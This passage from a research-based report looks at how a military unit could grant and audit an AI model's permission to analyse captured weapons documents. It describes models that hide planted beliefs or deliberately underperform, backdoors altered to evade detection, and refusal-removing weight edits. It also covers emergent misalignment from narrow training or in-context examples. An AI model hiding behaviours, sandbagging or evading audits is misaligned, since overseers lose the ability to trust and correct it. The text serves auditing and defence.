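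The simplest method needs only the models' outputs. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, start from the fact that a language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next. For a stretch of text x and a candidate token v, the difference between the two models is

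d(v, x) = ℓ(v | x; w′) − ℓ(v | x; w),

where ℓ is the score. A positive d means that the further training made v more likely at that point.

The auditor runs both models over about 1,000 passages of ordinary web text unrelated to the suspected training. At each of the first 30 tokens in every passage, 30,000 positions in all, she records the 100 tokens with the largest d. She then counts how often each token was recorded. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each would be recorded about 20 times by chance. A token recorded thousands of times is one that the training favoured in many unrelated contexts.

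The method works because narrow training also affects how a model scores words in unrelated text. A model further trained on cake baking gives the word "cake" a slightly higher score even in a passage about something else. The effect is usually too small to notice in the model's replies, but it is visible in the scores.

Kocher and colleagues tested their method, Diff Mining, on models whose special training material had been diluted with up to twice as much ordinary text. They compared it with a method that reads the models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while it processes text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture. A GPT-5 agent that had to describe the training also did better with the token list than without it.

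They also tried to separate several subjects taught at once. One model had learned false facts about cake baking and about comments in computer code. A statistical technique that groups tokens by how often they rise together produced one group about baking, in English and Chinese, and another mostly about code. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, left over from headings in the artificial training documents. An auditor who did not know about those headings could easily have spent a day investigating the fragments.

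For the six analysts' model, the list would probably contain words about rocket motors and fuzes, which the inspector could have predicted from the training record. Words about a subject missing from the record would be more useful to her, because they would suggest that the record is incomplete. The method requires only the scores, so a company could in principle let her run it without handing over the weights of either checkpoint.

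Auditors can also begin with the weights. They split ΔW into a sum of simple parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

ordered from the strongest to the weakest. In each part, v is the internal pattern that sets the change off, u is what the change then adds to the model's running calculation, and σ is its strength. Since ΔW contains millions of numbers, cutting it down to a few strong parts makes it manageable. The auditor still has to translate u into words. The usual shortcut is to feed u straight into the model's last step, where it converts its internal numbers into scores for tokens. This is crude, because the layers in between would have altered u on the way. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore add a lens, a matrix that estimates how a small nudge at one layer typically affects the final output.

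### Asking the changed model what it learned

Someone still has to interpret a list of words, so Goel and colleagues tried to get a plain sentence instead. They trained an adapter that can be added to a changed model to make it answer questions about its further training.

To train the adapter, they made 4,760 small weight changes whose effects they already knew. Each change gave a model a liking for some topic, such as basketball, which appeared in its replies only when the user's message contained a secret trigger. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the changes and tested it on the other 100 by asking, "What topic were you trained on?" Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5 by how close they came to the truth. On a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, the adapter scored 4.76. Asking the changed model the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from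 its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Guessing worked about as well as the adapter only when the guesser also had the trigger, which a real auditor would not have.

A second experiment used models trained on news stories. The adapter had to produce the headline that 100 invented stories had in common, although that headline never appeared in the training data. It scored 4.22 on the same Qwen3 model and 4.56 on one of Google's Gemma models.

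These are impressive scores on very easy cases, since each model had learned one thing and the adapter had to answer one question. The topic adapter's score dropped to 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. Asking the models without any adapter worked about as well. To get an adapter that could describe changes like the six analysts', someone would have to build thousands of weight changes with known effects on refusals about weapons and train the adapter on them. Goel and colleagues expect larger and more varied training sets to help, but they have not shown this.

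Goel and colleagues also retrained the adapter to report the three digits that trigger each hidden topic, but it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five models they tried. They suggest that triggers may be harder to recover than behaviours, and give the example of a short program that prints "yes" if the SHA-256 hash of the user's input equals a stored value, and "no" otherwise. Anyone reading the code would see that it can print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is practically impossible.

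That program is also a counterexample to the argument from readability. It is a few lines long and a beginner could follow it, but nobody can list the inputs to which it answers "yes". A text grant has a milder form of the same problem, because a model with billions of weights carries it out, and reading the grant shows little about how that model will respond to every possible request.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

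A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters or a topic. Backdoors are the hardest case for anyone inspecting a weight change, because the model acts normally in every test that doesn't include the trigger. An agency has reason to worry about them when it gets weights from a contractor or the internet, and less reason when its own engineers did the training.

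Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five behaviours in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. One made the model steer its answers towards whales, another made it comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and a third gave it a negative view of a public figure. They then ran methods based on weights, activations and output scores on all five and recorded how high each method ranked a word naming the behaviour. The vocabulary had 72,558 entries after they merged near-duplicates, so ranking the word first is strong evidence that a method detected the behaviour, while ranking it 30,000th is no evidence.

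The best method was based on the weights and used an improved version of the lens. It put a telling word among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. For ordinary backdoors, the simple comparison of output scores often did just as well. The results changed when Petrowitsch and colleagues altered the whale model to make the backdoor harder to find:

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | Same behaviour, weights rearranged | Only input-reading weights changed |
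|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, improved lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, improved lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output scores (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Each number is the best position of a whale word on that list. Diff Mining and the activation method depend on the leak into ordinary text, so they fail if someone trains the leak away. The weight method does not need the leak, but it depends on how the weights are arranged, and someone can rearrange them without changing what the model does. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that auditors should use methods of both types, because none of those they tested withstood every alteration. They did not test the alterations in combination.

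Even the successful readings need careful interpretation. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. For harmful requests, the control therefore always learned to refuse. When they did this training with an adapter, the best method ranked words such as "illegal" and "unethical" as high for the control as for the backdoored model, which had learned to drop its refusals on cue. The readout showed that training had affected refusal, but not whether the model had learned to keep refusing or to stop on cue.

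This matters for permissions because the engineers change the six analysts' model in order to alter its refusals. Suppose they produced one version that refuses less about captured rockets and another that refuses more. A reviewer reading the two weight differences might find the same words at the top of both lists. She would have to question the models to tell them apart, as she would with a text grant.

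Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the triggers themselves, with more success than Goel and colleagues. Their method ranks words by how strongly the weights applied to a layer's input now respond to them. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors. Those triggers also ranked highly in the controls, because the controls had been trained on the same prompts, so a high rank shows only that the word was prominent in training. To tell whether a word is a trigger, an auditor would have to add it to ordinary requests and watch for a change.

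These results come from a single model family at one size, with one training run per model. Examples of the planted behaviour also made up between 20% and 50% of the further training. If a contractor hid a few dozen examples among 4,000 genuine weapons documents, the strongest parts of ΔW would mostly reflect the weapons documents, and the hidden behaviour could rank too low for the auditor to look at it. The controls also did not include a model with a legitimate reason to know the subject. If a reviewer found "fuze" at the top of the list for the six analysts' model, that would be expected, because the engineers were supposed to teach it about weapons.

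Better methods would reduce these problems but could not remove them. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that backdoors can in principle be undetectable, and infer that no detector can be complete. A test that finds nothing can therefore never rule out a hidden behaviour, although the backdoors in these experiments were detectable. An agency that accepts changed weights is also relying on the people who changed them and on the record of what they did.

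### Auditors who do not know the answer

In most of the experiments above, the researchers planted a behaviour and then checked whether their method pointed to it. An inspector has no known answer to check against, so blind tests, in which one team plants a behaviour and others have to find it, are closer to her situation.

Kocher and colleagues describe an auditing exercise that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. A model had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during its training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. Further training then taught the model to hide these beliefs. Several teams tried to find out what was wrong with it, and some failed even after tens of hours of work.

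Those teams did not have the original model to compare with, as Goel and colleagues point out. Kocher and colleagues had it when they ran Diff Mining on a public copy of the experiment, built on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. With no guess about what to look for, they found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs in a single pass. "Chocolate" was eighth on the list, and several forms of "AI" were near the top, which fits the beliefs' shared theme.

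The comparison suggests that access to the approved version helps, but it doesn't compare the two groups fairly. Kocher and colleagues had the full list when they matched the tokens to the beliefs, and some of the matches are loose. They count "Tech" as a sign that the model believes reward models like replies urging people to follow technological progress. Someone without the list would learn almost nothing from "Tech". Even "chocolate" reveals the subject of a belief but not its content, since the model might equally have learned to warn people off chocolate.

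The result also depended on the text the models were reading. Spanish or multilingual passages brought out words for colours, which matched a belief about replies in Spanish. A set of school mathematics problems brought out a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who used only English web pages would have missed both beliefs without any sign of the gap. For the six analysts, the obvious precaution is to run the comparison on text in the languages of the captured papers as well as in English.

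Auditors did worse in another blind test, also reported by Kocher and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain kinds of task. The team had to identify those models and the tasks, and it classified one of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average, although it could not have identified the tasks. This kind of fault would matter to a military unit, because a modified model that quietly does worse at estimating a rocket's range would still write fluent reports.

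Our inspector would be better placed than these teams if the unit had kept the approved checkpoint and an honest training record. But the teams in the auditing game knew there was something to find. She would not know whether w′ contained any unwanted behaviour, so if she found nothing after a week, she could not tell whether to stop or keep looking.

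## Testing what a change did

Nobody can list the effects of paragraph WD-3 or of a new checkpoint by reading it, so the unit has to sample them. Testers send the model many requests, read the replies and count the failures. For the six analysts, the model fails if it refuses a request that the grant covers or gives help that the grant forbids, such as advice on making a rocket more reliable. Refusals are common enough that a few hundred requests give a fair estimate of the rate. Forbidden help should be rare, and confirming that takes far more requests.

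### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the model gives forbidden help in a share p of requests. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the testers want to know how high p could still be. By convention, they reject any value of p that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

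(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a change is tested in n trials with no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one of those trials fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the testers need about 47,000 trials in total with no second failure.

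A rate of 1 in 10,000 is not an especially strict target. If each of the six analysts sends 50 requests per working day, they will send about 19,000 during the 90 days, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about two replies containing forbidden help.

The rule assumes that the trials resemble the requests analysts will send. Sending one question about a rocket motor 30,000 times would only establish an upper limit on the failure rate for that question. Somebody also has to judge the 30,000 replies, and testers usually give that job to another model. FitzGerald and colleagues compared three judge models on the same replies in their study of military refusals, and each pair agreed on 98.6% to 99.4% of them. That is good enough for measuring refusals, but disagreement on one reply in 100 is about a hundred times more frequent than the failures the testers are looking for, so people would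 have to read about 300 disputed replies.

Judges can also be wrong even when they agree. When FitzGerald and colleagues relied on a model alone to judge every reply, it marked many complete answers as refusals because the violent content triggered its own safety training. They fixed this by first searching the replies for phrases such as "I can't" and sending only the matches to the judge. This fix doesn't work for testers looking for forbidden help, because they have no such phrase to search for.

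### Permissions in combination

The unit may want more than one permission. If it can switch k permissions on or off independently, the model can be in 2ᵏ states. Five permissions give 32 states, which would require 960,000 trials at 30,000 per state. Ten permissions would require more than 30 million.

The effect of one paragraph may depend on the others, so testing each permission separately could miss some effects, though it would take much less work. For example, an analyst might have both WD-3 and a paragraph that allows detailed advice on planning raids. The model might then apply the ban on improving the devices more loosely than it would with WD-3 alone.

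Text grants also need testing, even though the agency has already approved the weights. The testers who approved w sampled from p(y | x; w), while the six analysts get outputs from p(y | x, c; w). Five paragraphs, each included or left out, produce 32 contexts, just as five separately trained adapters produce 32 models, and each context or model needs its own trials.

A text grant does avoid retesting for the other thirty-four analysts. They still use w without the paragraph, so the earlier results still hold for them. If the unit replaces the shared model with w′, testers have to recheck everything the forty analysts do, including work unrelated to weapons, because narrow training can change behaviour on other subjects.

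A change to the filter takes the least work to test. The filter doesn't affect what the model writes, so engineers can save one set of 30,000 replies and run it through the filter at every setting. Saved replies can't be reused this way to test an enforced setting that gives the model access to a tool, because the tool's results go into the model's context and may change its replies.

Agencies can cut the number of trials in several ways, and most of them work for both approaches:

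- **Fixed roles.** If staff can hold permissions only in four set combinations, there are four states to test, or 120,000 trials. An agency could go further and train one model with all five permissions, which needs only 30,000 trials, but then an analyst who needs one permission gets five.
- **Pairs.** Testers can try the model with no permissions, with each one alone and with every pair. For five permissions that makes 16 states, half the work, but they would miss any problem that needs three permissions at once.
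- **A short test first.** A model that fails on 1% of requests will fail at least once in 300 trials about 95% of the time. Bad changes are therefore cheap to reject, and only good ones need the full 30,000.
- **Hard questions.** Suppose 1% of requests could plausibly lead to forbidden help. If the model passes 300 of these, its failure rate on them is below about 1%, so its rate over all requests is below 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000.

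The last method reduces the work a hundredfold, but only if the other 99% of requests can't go wrong. That assumption is fairly safe for a paragraph that the software adds only to requests with captured documents attached, but much less safe for changed weights. Model diffing could suggest more subjects for the hard questions, but it could not show that the list of subjects was complete.

### What it cost to remove refusals from one military model

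FitzGerald and colleagues measured what a weight change improved and what it made worse. Veterans wrote their 221 questions without AI assistance. They looked for questions that would come up often and covered different tasks, ranks and levels of experience.

Because 221 questions is a small set, the researchers also had models write two larger ones. For the first, gpt-oss-120b wrote 1,047 questions in 62 categories. Some were unanswerable, such as one about the electronic defences of an unnamed aircraft carrier. For the second, three models wrote 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. Models that refused more of the veterans' questions also refused more of the variations, with a correlation above 0.9. This could help a tester who needs 30,000 questions, but the variations were easier. Command R+ answered 69.3% of them and only 17.5% of the originals. Machine-written questions can help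 to rank models, but a tester who relied on them would underestimate how often models refuse analysts' questions.

Only three of the 31 public models answered more than half of the veterans' questions, and the median model answered 28.5%. Refusal rates were 45.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus, 60.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95.2% for GPT 5.2. The makers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions when it replied directly and 16.6% when it reasoned first. Testers should therefore test each set of permissions with reasoning on and off, which doubles the number of states to test.

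The researchers then took EdgeRunner's 20B model, which answered 3.0% of the questions, and edited its weights to remove refusals. The edited version answered 69.5%. It still refused 29.0% and deflected 1.5%. To find out what the edit had damaged, they compared the two versions on ten tests of military knowledge and seven general tests. They also tried weaker and stronger edits:

| Veterans' questions answered | Average change, military tests | Average change, general tests | Change on TruthfulQA |
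|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (before the edit) | – | – | – |
| 39.2% | −0.1% | −0.9% | −7.6% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% | −15.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |
| 82.7% (strongest edit) | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% |

The changes are relative, so a 2% loss means that a model that used to answer 80 questions correctly now answers about 78. The first 66 points of improvement came with little loss, and the next 24 came with about six times as much on the military tests. With the strongest edit, the model lost about a third of its score on the military tests and answered fewer of the veterans' questions than it did after a milder edit.

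Some scores fell much more than the average. The version that lost only 2.3% overall on the general tests lost 13.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. An agency that approved the model on its average score would get one noticeably more likely to repeat a common error. With a slightly stronger edit, the score on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16.2%, while one of the tests for combat medics hardly changed. FitzGerald and colleagues read cases that only the original model had got right and found no pattern. The edited model reasoned at the same length but was wrong more often. Testers could not have predicted which subjects' scores would fall, so they would have to test each subject the unit works on.

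They would not have caught the damage from a quick summary figure either. The same kind of edit raised the answer rate of Google's Gemma 3 12B from about 42% to 95.5%. The usual measure of how far an edit shifts a model's output probabilities was low on sample requests, yet the model's scores fell by an average of 12.3% on the general tests and by 27.8% on a set of very difficult science questions.

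With 221 questions, the margin of error on an answer rate of 69.5% is about six points either way. EdgeRunner's other military model, built on Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7% without such an edit, so choosing a different starting model may achieve nearly as much. The military tests are private, but members of the US military and civil servants can ask to audit them. The researchers compared the model before and after the edit, but did not compare the edit with a text grant.

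The largest gap is that the study does not show whether the edited model also began answering requests that a military model should decline. All of the veterans' questions were legitimate, so a higher answer rate was always an improvement. To check for this failure with the six analysts, the testers would need a second set of questions asking for help that the grant forbids.

### The case for training a military model from the start

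FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that removing refusals after training is a stopgap. By their figures, a model with answer rates in the high 90s loses between 10% and 30% on its core tasks, which they consider unacceptable. They recommend deeper specialisation, in which developers run the whole later part of training themselves and leave out the safety examples that teach a model to refuse military questions. Such a model would have no refusals to remove, so it would avoid this loss. Developers could keep much of the safety training, such as protection of personal information, and leave out only what prevents soldiers from carrying out a mission.

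The argument is plausible, since the table shows that the edits became much more harmful as the researchers pushed the answer rate up. But the study did not test a model trained this way, so it cannot show that one would do better, and EdgeRunner has a commercial interest because it sells military models. The stated aim of zero refusals would also be hard to demonstrate. Even if such a model answered all 221 questions, its true refusal rate could be as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

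### What the rules require after a change

The Pentagon's strictest rules on re-testing apply to weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves and those that help an operator do so, for example by suggesting targets. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover the analysts' document work, but it could apply if the unit connected the same model to a targeting system.

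Once such a weapon has passed its first operational tests, any further change must be tested to confirm that critical safety features still work. This applies to new wording as well as new weights. Testers must also identify any new "operating state", which the directive defines as a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system. A permission that software can switch on and off seems to fit that definition, and if so, five permissions could mean 32 states. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides how much extra testing each state needs, and may require new tests of the whole system if a change affects how the system moves between states.

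Most fully autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Adding a paragraph to the model's context that allowed a new class of targets could therefore require a new review even if the weights stayed the same, while a small retraining might not require one.

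These rules may have changed already or may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that.

Software that is not a weapon usually needs an authorisation to operate before it can run on a government network. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer, reports that this approval routinely takes three to six months or longer. A new checkpoint looks like new software and probably gets this review more often than a new paragraph in the model's context, though the paragraph may change the replies just as much.

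Courtney also cites a Pentagon manual that requires the government to test AI on data independent of the contractor's training data. So if engineers train w′ on 4,000 weapons documents, the unit must set aside other captured papers for testing. A text grant uses no training data, so the unit can test it on any papers it has. Under either approach, each service sets its own standard of evidence and need not accept another's results.

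ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 department order on counter-drone systems, under which a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This is sensible for hardware, where engineers can often tell from a drawing whether a new part matters. The rule would be circular for a language model, since people have to test the model to find out whether a change created new risk.

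A new Pentagon software policy may be more useful. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the department wants to connect operational evaluation to delivery pipelines, the automated systems that build and check software after each change. The policy concerns software in general, but an agency could put its 30,000 trials in such a pipeline and run them whenever someone edited a paragraph or loaded a new checkpoint.

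### A new model within thirty days

Testing has to start over with each new base model, and the Pentagon wants new models quickly. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that directs its AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The strategy makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

The 960,000 trials would fit into 30 days at 32,000 a day, or about 22 a minute. Reading the replies would be harder. If the judges disagreed on 1% of them, people would have to read 9,600, which would take one reviewer eight working weeks at two minutes each. With four fixed roles, it would take one week.

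The approaches differ in what the unit can carry over to the new model:

| Approach | Carries over | The unit must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Text grant | Wording, list of accounts | Trials for each combination in use, and the wording if the results are poor |
| Enforced setting | Filter setting, list of accounts | One set of replies, which it then runs through the filter |
| Weight change | Training documents, test questions | The training, then trials on all the work that uses the new checkpoint |

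The difference ΔW is calculated for the old model, and engineers generally cannot add it to a new model with a different design. They have to repeat the training, which only the vendor can do if it keeps the weights private. The full military training that FitzGerald and colleagues recommend would be the most expensive to repeat. An agency could instead keep its changed model for a year, but the strategy rules out working with models that are "months or years old".

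An agency that runs its own copy of a model can decide when to replace it, so its test results remain valid until then. A text grant on such a copy is as stable as a weight change.

The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials should remove, and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. According to Courtney, however, Congress required a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures, in section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, and the board cannot waive that requirement.

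The unit can meet the 30-day target without giving its analysts an untested combination. The entry for account A17 already lists the model for which officials approved the grant, so the software can check the model's version along with the account and the date. The thirty-four analysts without a grant move to a new model as soon as the agency approves it, while the six with a grant stay on the old one until the testers finish their trials.

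## Keeping a permission to the people and purposes it was meant for

The unit meant its permission for six analysts, one set of captured papers and the 90 days from 1 March to 29 May. These limits on users, purposes and period are the permission's scope. Security engineers try to keep a scope as small as the work allows, a rule they call the principle of least privilege. NIST's catalogue includes it as control AC-6. A small scope limits the damage an analyst can do by mistake and what a thief can gain by stealing her account.

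The rule is easy to apply to files, because a person either can open a folder or cannot. A model's permission to answer more freely has no such clear boundary. It can spread to other people if someone outside the six gains access to the permissive version, and to other subjects if the model becomes freer with the six on matters unrelated to captured weapons.

### Requests with and without the grant

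Take any request x from one of the thirty-four other analysts. The software adds no paragraph to it, so the effect of a text grant on that request is

p(y | x; w) − p(y | x; w) = 0

for every response y, provided the software works. If the unit replaces the shared model instead, the effect is

p(y | x; w′) − p(y | x; w).

Training makes this difference large for weapons documents, and nothing holds it at zero for a request about fuel deliveries.

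People who favour weight changes can reply that the unit could run both models and route only the six to w′. Both approaches would then limit the permission by user and date equally well, and both would fail if the list of accounts were wrong.

Limiting the permission to its purpose is harder than limiting it to the right people, because the six people who have it also do work unrelated to rockets. A rule that applies the permission only to documents tagged "captured" would help equally whether the permission comes from a paragraph in the context or a second model with modified weights. But a single captured notebook may contain a drawing of a motor on one page and the home addresses of suspected informers on the next, and the model would read both with the same latitude. Software cannot separate the two pages, so it matters whether the model becomes freer only about weapons.

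### Narrow training, broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that departs from what developers intended, usually in a harmful way.

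The six analysts' training documents would be different, since they contain correct analyses for people entitled to them. Betley and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and found no broad misbehaviour. That result offers little reassurance about permissions, because Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the test on GPT-4.1 and found that the model misbehaved at significant rates when the questions included cues from the training, such as a statement that the task was educational.

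They found the same pattern when they diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model eight open questions, 100 times each, once plainly and once with an instruction to put the answer in a code template like the one in the training data:

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, with template | GPT-4.1, with template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
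| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The figures are the share of misaligned answers. Without the template, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. With the template, even 5% insecure code caused some misbehaviour. The 500 undeclared examples that worried the inspector would be a larger share than 5%.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 80% normal recipes and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked about boredom on a road trip, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip.

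Cues of this kind are rare for most users, but the six analysts would see them constantly because the unit trained w′ on documents like the ones they handle every day. If w′ had picked up some unwanted behaviour along with its knowledge of fuzes, an access list would protect the thirty-four, but the six would encounter the behaviour often. Testers would probably miss it if they used ordinary questions, so they should ask about unrelated subjects in the layout and vocabulary of the captured papers.

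Engineers might include paragraph WD-3 in every training example to try to teach the model to be permissive only when the paragraph is present. A related method, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training examples that the bad behaviour is acceptable, then omits that statement after training. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on three datasets. The method prevented misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, but the misbehaviour returned when prompts included the original statement or harmless statements of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. If permissions work the same way, which nobody has tested, a paragraph that forbids weapons analysis could partly unlock it. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples with written-out reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

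The spread is not random, though. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could partly predict it before training. For each test question x, they took the original model's activations h(x) at the end of the question and compared them with the average m over the training questions:

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), m).

The distance d is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Li and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice or on insecure code, then had another model score how harmful their answers to 822 questions were. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, harmfulness fell as distance grew. The correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that a more distant question always got a less harmful answer. For models without this training, it was −0.07.

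The unit could use this to choose which of its subjects to test first. But Li and colleagues reported the layer with the best correlation for each model, and their judge's scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.60). They also chose questions that a malicious model could plausibly answer harmfully, so their rates do not describe everyday use.

The misbehaviour also depended on the format of the training data. Rewriting the same content in another form, such as medical advice as computer code, cut it by 52.5% on average. When the training data was advice, open-ended questions tended to resemble it most. Weapons documents with full analyses are a kind of advice, so a question such as "what should we do about this depot?" would deserve more testing than "translate this sentence".

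### Training on surveillance and autonomy

Hardly any of this research uses data like the Pentagon's. One exception grew out of Anthropic's dispute with the department, in which the company insisted on restrictions against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute*, a 2026 forum post, reports a small experiment on whether training a model for such uses might damage it more generally.

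The researchers made three datasets of 3,000 questions with bad answers. The answers in two of them gave advice that would erode privacy, mildly in one and strongly in the other, such as not turning on two-factor authentication. Those in the third encouraged rash action without human approval. The researchers generated the answers with a version of Qwen 3 8B that no longer refused requests. They then trained a separate copy of a 6.9-billion-weight model on each dataset and asked every copy open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored the responses. The researchers counted a response as emergent misalignment if it was coherent, badly aligned and unrelated to the training subject.

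| Training data | Emergent misalignment | Average alignment score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 74.1 |
| Privacy erosion, mild | 0.25% | 79.0 |
| Privacy erosion, strong | 11.25% | 55.0 |
| Rash autonomous action | 0.00% | 74.3 |

All the rates are multiples of 0.25%, which would fit 400 answers per model. If so, the model trained on the strong privacy data gave 45 misaligned answers and the original model gave one. That difference is far too large to come from sampling chance, but there was only one training run, and another might give a different result.

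The researchers conclude that training a model for mass surveillance could make it misbehave elsewhere, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They trained the model to give people bad advice about their own privacy, whereas an intelligence agency would want accurate lists of who met whom. Training on covertly harmful advice is already known to cause misbehavior elsewhere, so the strong result may be due more to the bad advice than to surveillance. The autonomy data had no effect, and it contained nothing about weapons because the researchers did not want to vary two things at once. They call the work a proof of concept.

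A reader raised a different objection in the comments, that an agency might not need to train anything. It could split surveillance into tasks that each look harmless and give them to an unmodified model. The researchers doubted that every task could be split this way but agreed that the approach was possible. Leaving the weights unchanged therefore does not ensure that a model is used only for its intended purposes. Someone still has to review the requests together to see what they accomplish.

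### A habit that left its setting

ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt, and OpenAI trained a behaviour that it intended for only one of them, "Nerdy". *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, a reward signal used to train the "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures.

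Most of the effect stayed in the Nerdy personality, where OpenAI had put it. Nerdy answers were 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other answers. But as mentions increased during training under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. GPT-5.5 also mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

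OpenAI attributes part of the spread to reusing answers from one stage of training, which contained the habit, as examples in a later stage. The unit can prevent this by keeping the six analysts' transcripts out of any later training data. It cannot as easily prevent the habit from spreading through the weights, because the same weights produce the Nerdy answers and all the others.

Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, but a slight increase in a model's willingness to discuss explosives with everyone would be much harder to find, because no single word identifies it.

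### Examples in the context can spread too

Grants avoid the problems of training but have their own. Nikita Afonin and colleagues found that narrow bad examples in the context can cause broad misbehaviour without any change to the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates when this happens.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview received eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as earlier answers by the assistant or as excerpts from documents. It then answered 64 other questions, and the test was repeated with ten different sets of examples. When the advice appeared as earlier answers, the rate of misaligned replies was about 30 percentage points higher for finance and 32 higher for sports than when the same text appeared in documents, where the rate stayed below 1%. The difference remained on the 35 questions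 furthest from money and physical risk.

Asking the model to continue in the style of the examples also raised the rate of misaligned replies for the finance documents from 0% to 68%. The same request produced no misaligned replies when the advice was sound instead of reckless. So the model needed both bad content and a reason to treat it as a pattern to follow before it gave misaligned replies.

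Liu and colleagues found no such gap in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. For Gemini, a system message that labelled the material as untrusted evidence cut the rate from between 40% and 56% to zero in four tests of 105 replies each. By the rule of three, the true rate in each test could still be nearly 3%, and Liu and colleagues did not try attacks designed to defeat the message.

The captured papers include handouts for training recruits that are full of bad advice. These results suggest that the unit should pass them to the model as labelled documents and write its grants as rules, without sample answers taken from old transcripts. WD-3 is already written this way. If something does go wrong, it affects only the conversation that contains the examples, whereas anything w′ has learned is present in every conversation.

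### Which instruction should win

A model receives everything in its context as text, including the agency's paragraph, the analyst's question and a sentence in a captured letter. Any of these might include a claim that the user has special permission, so developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines by which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict.

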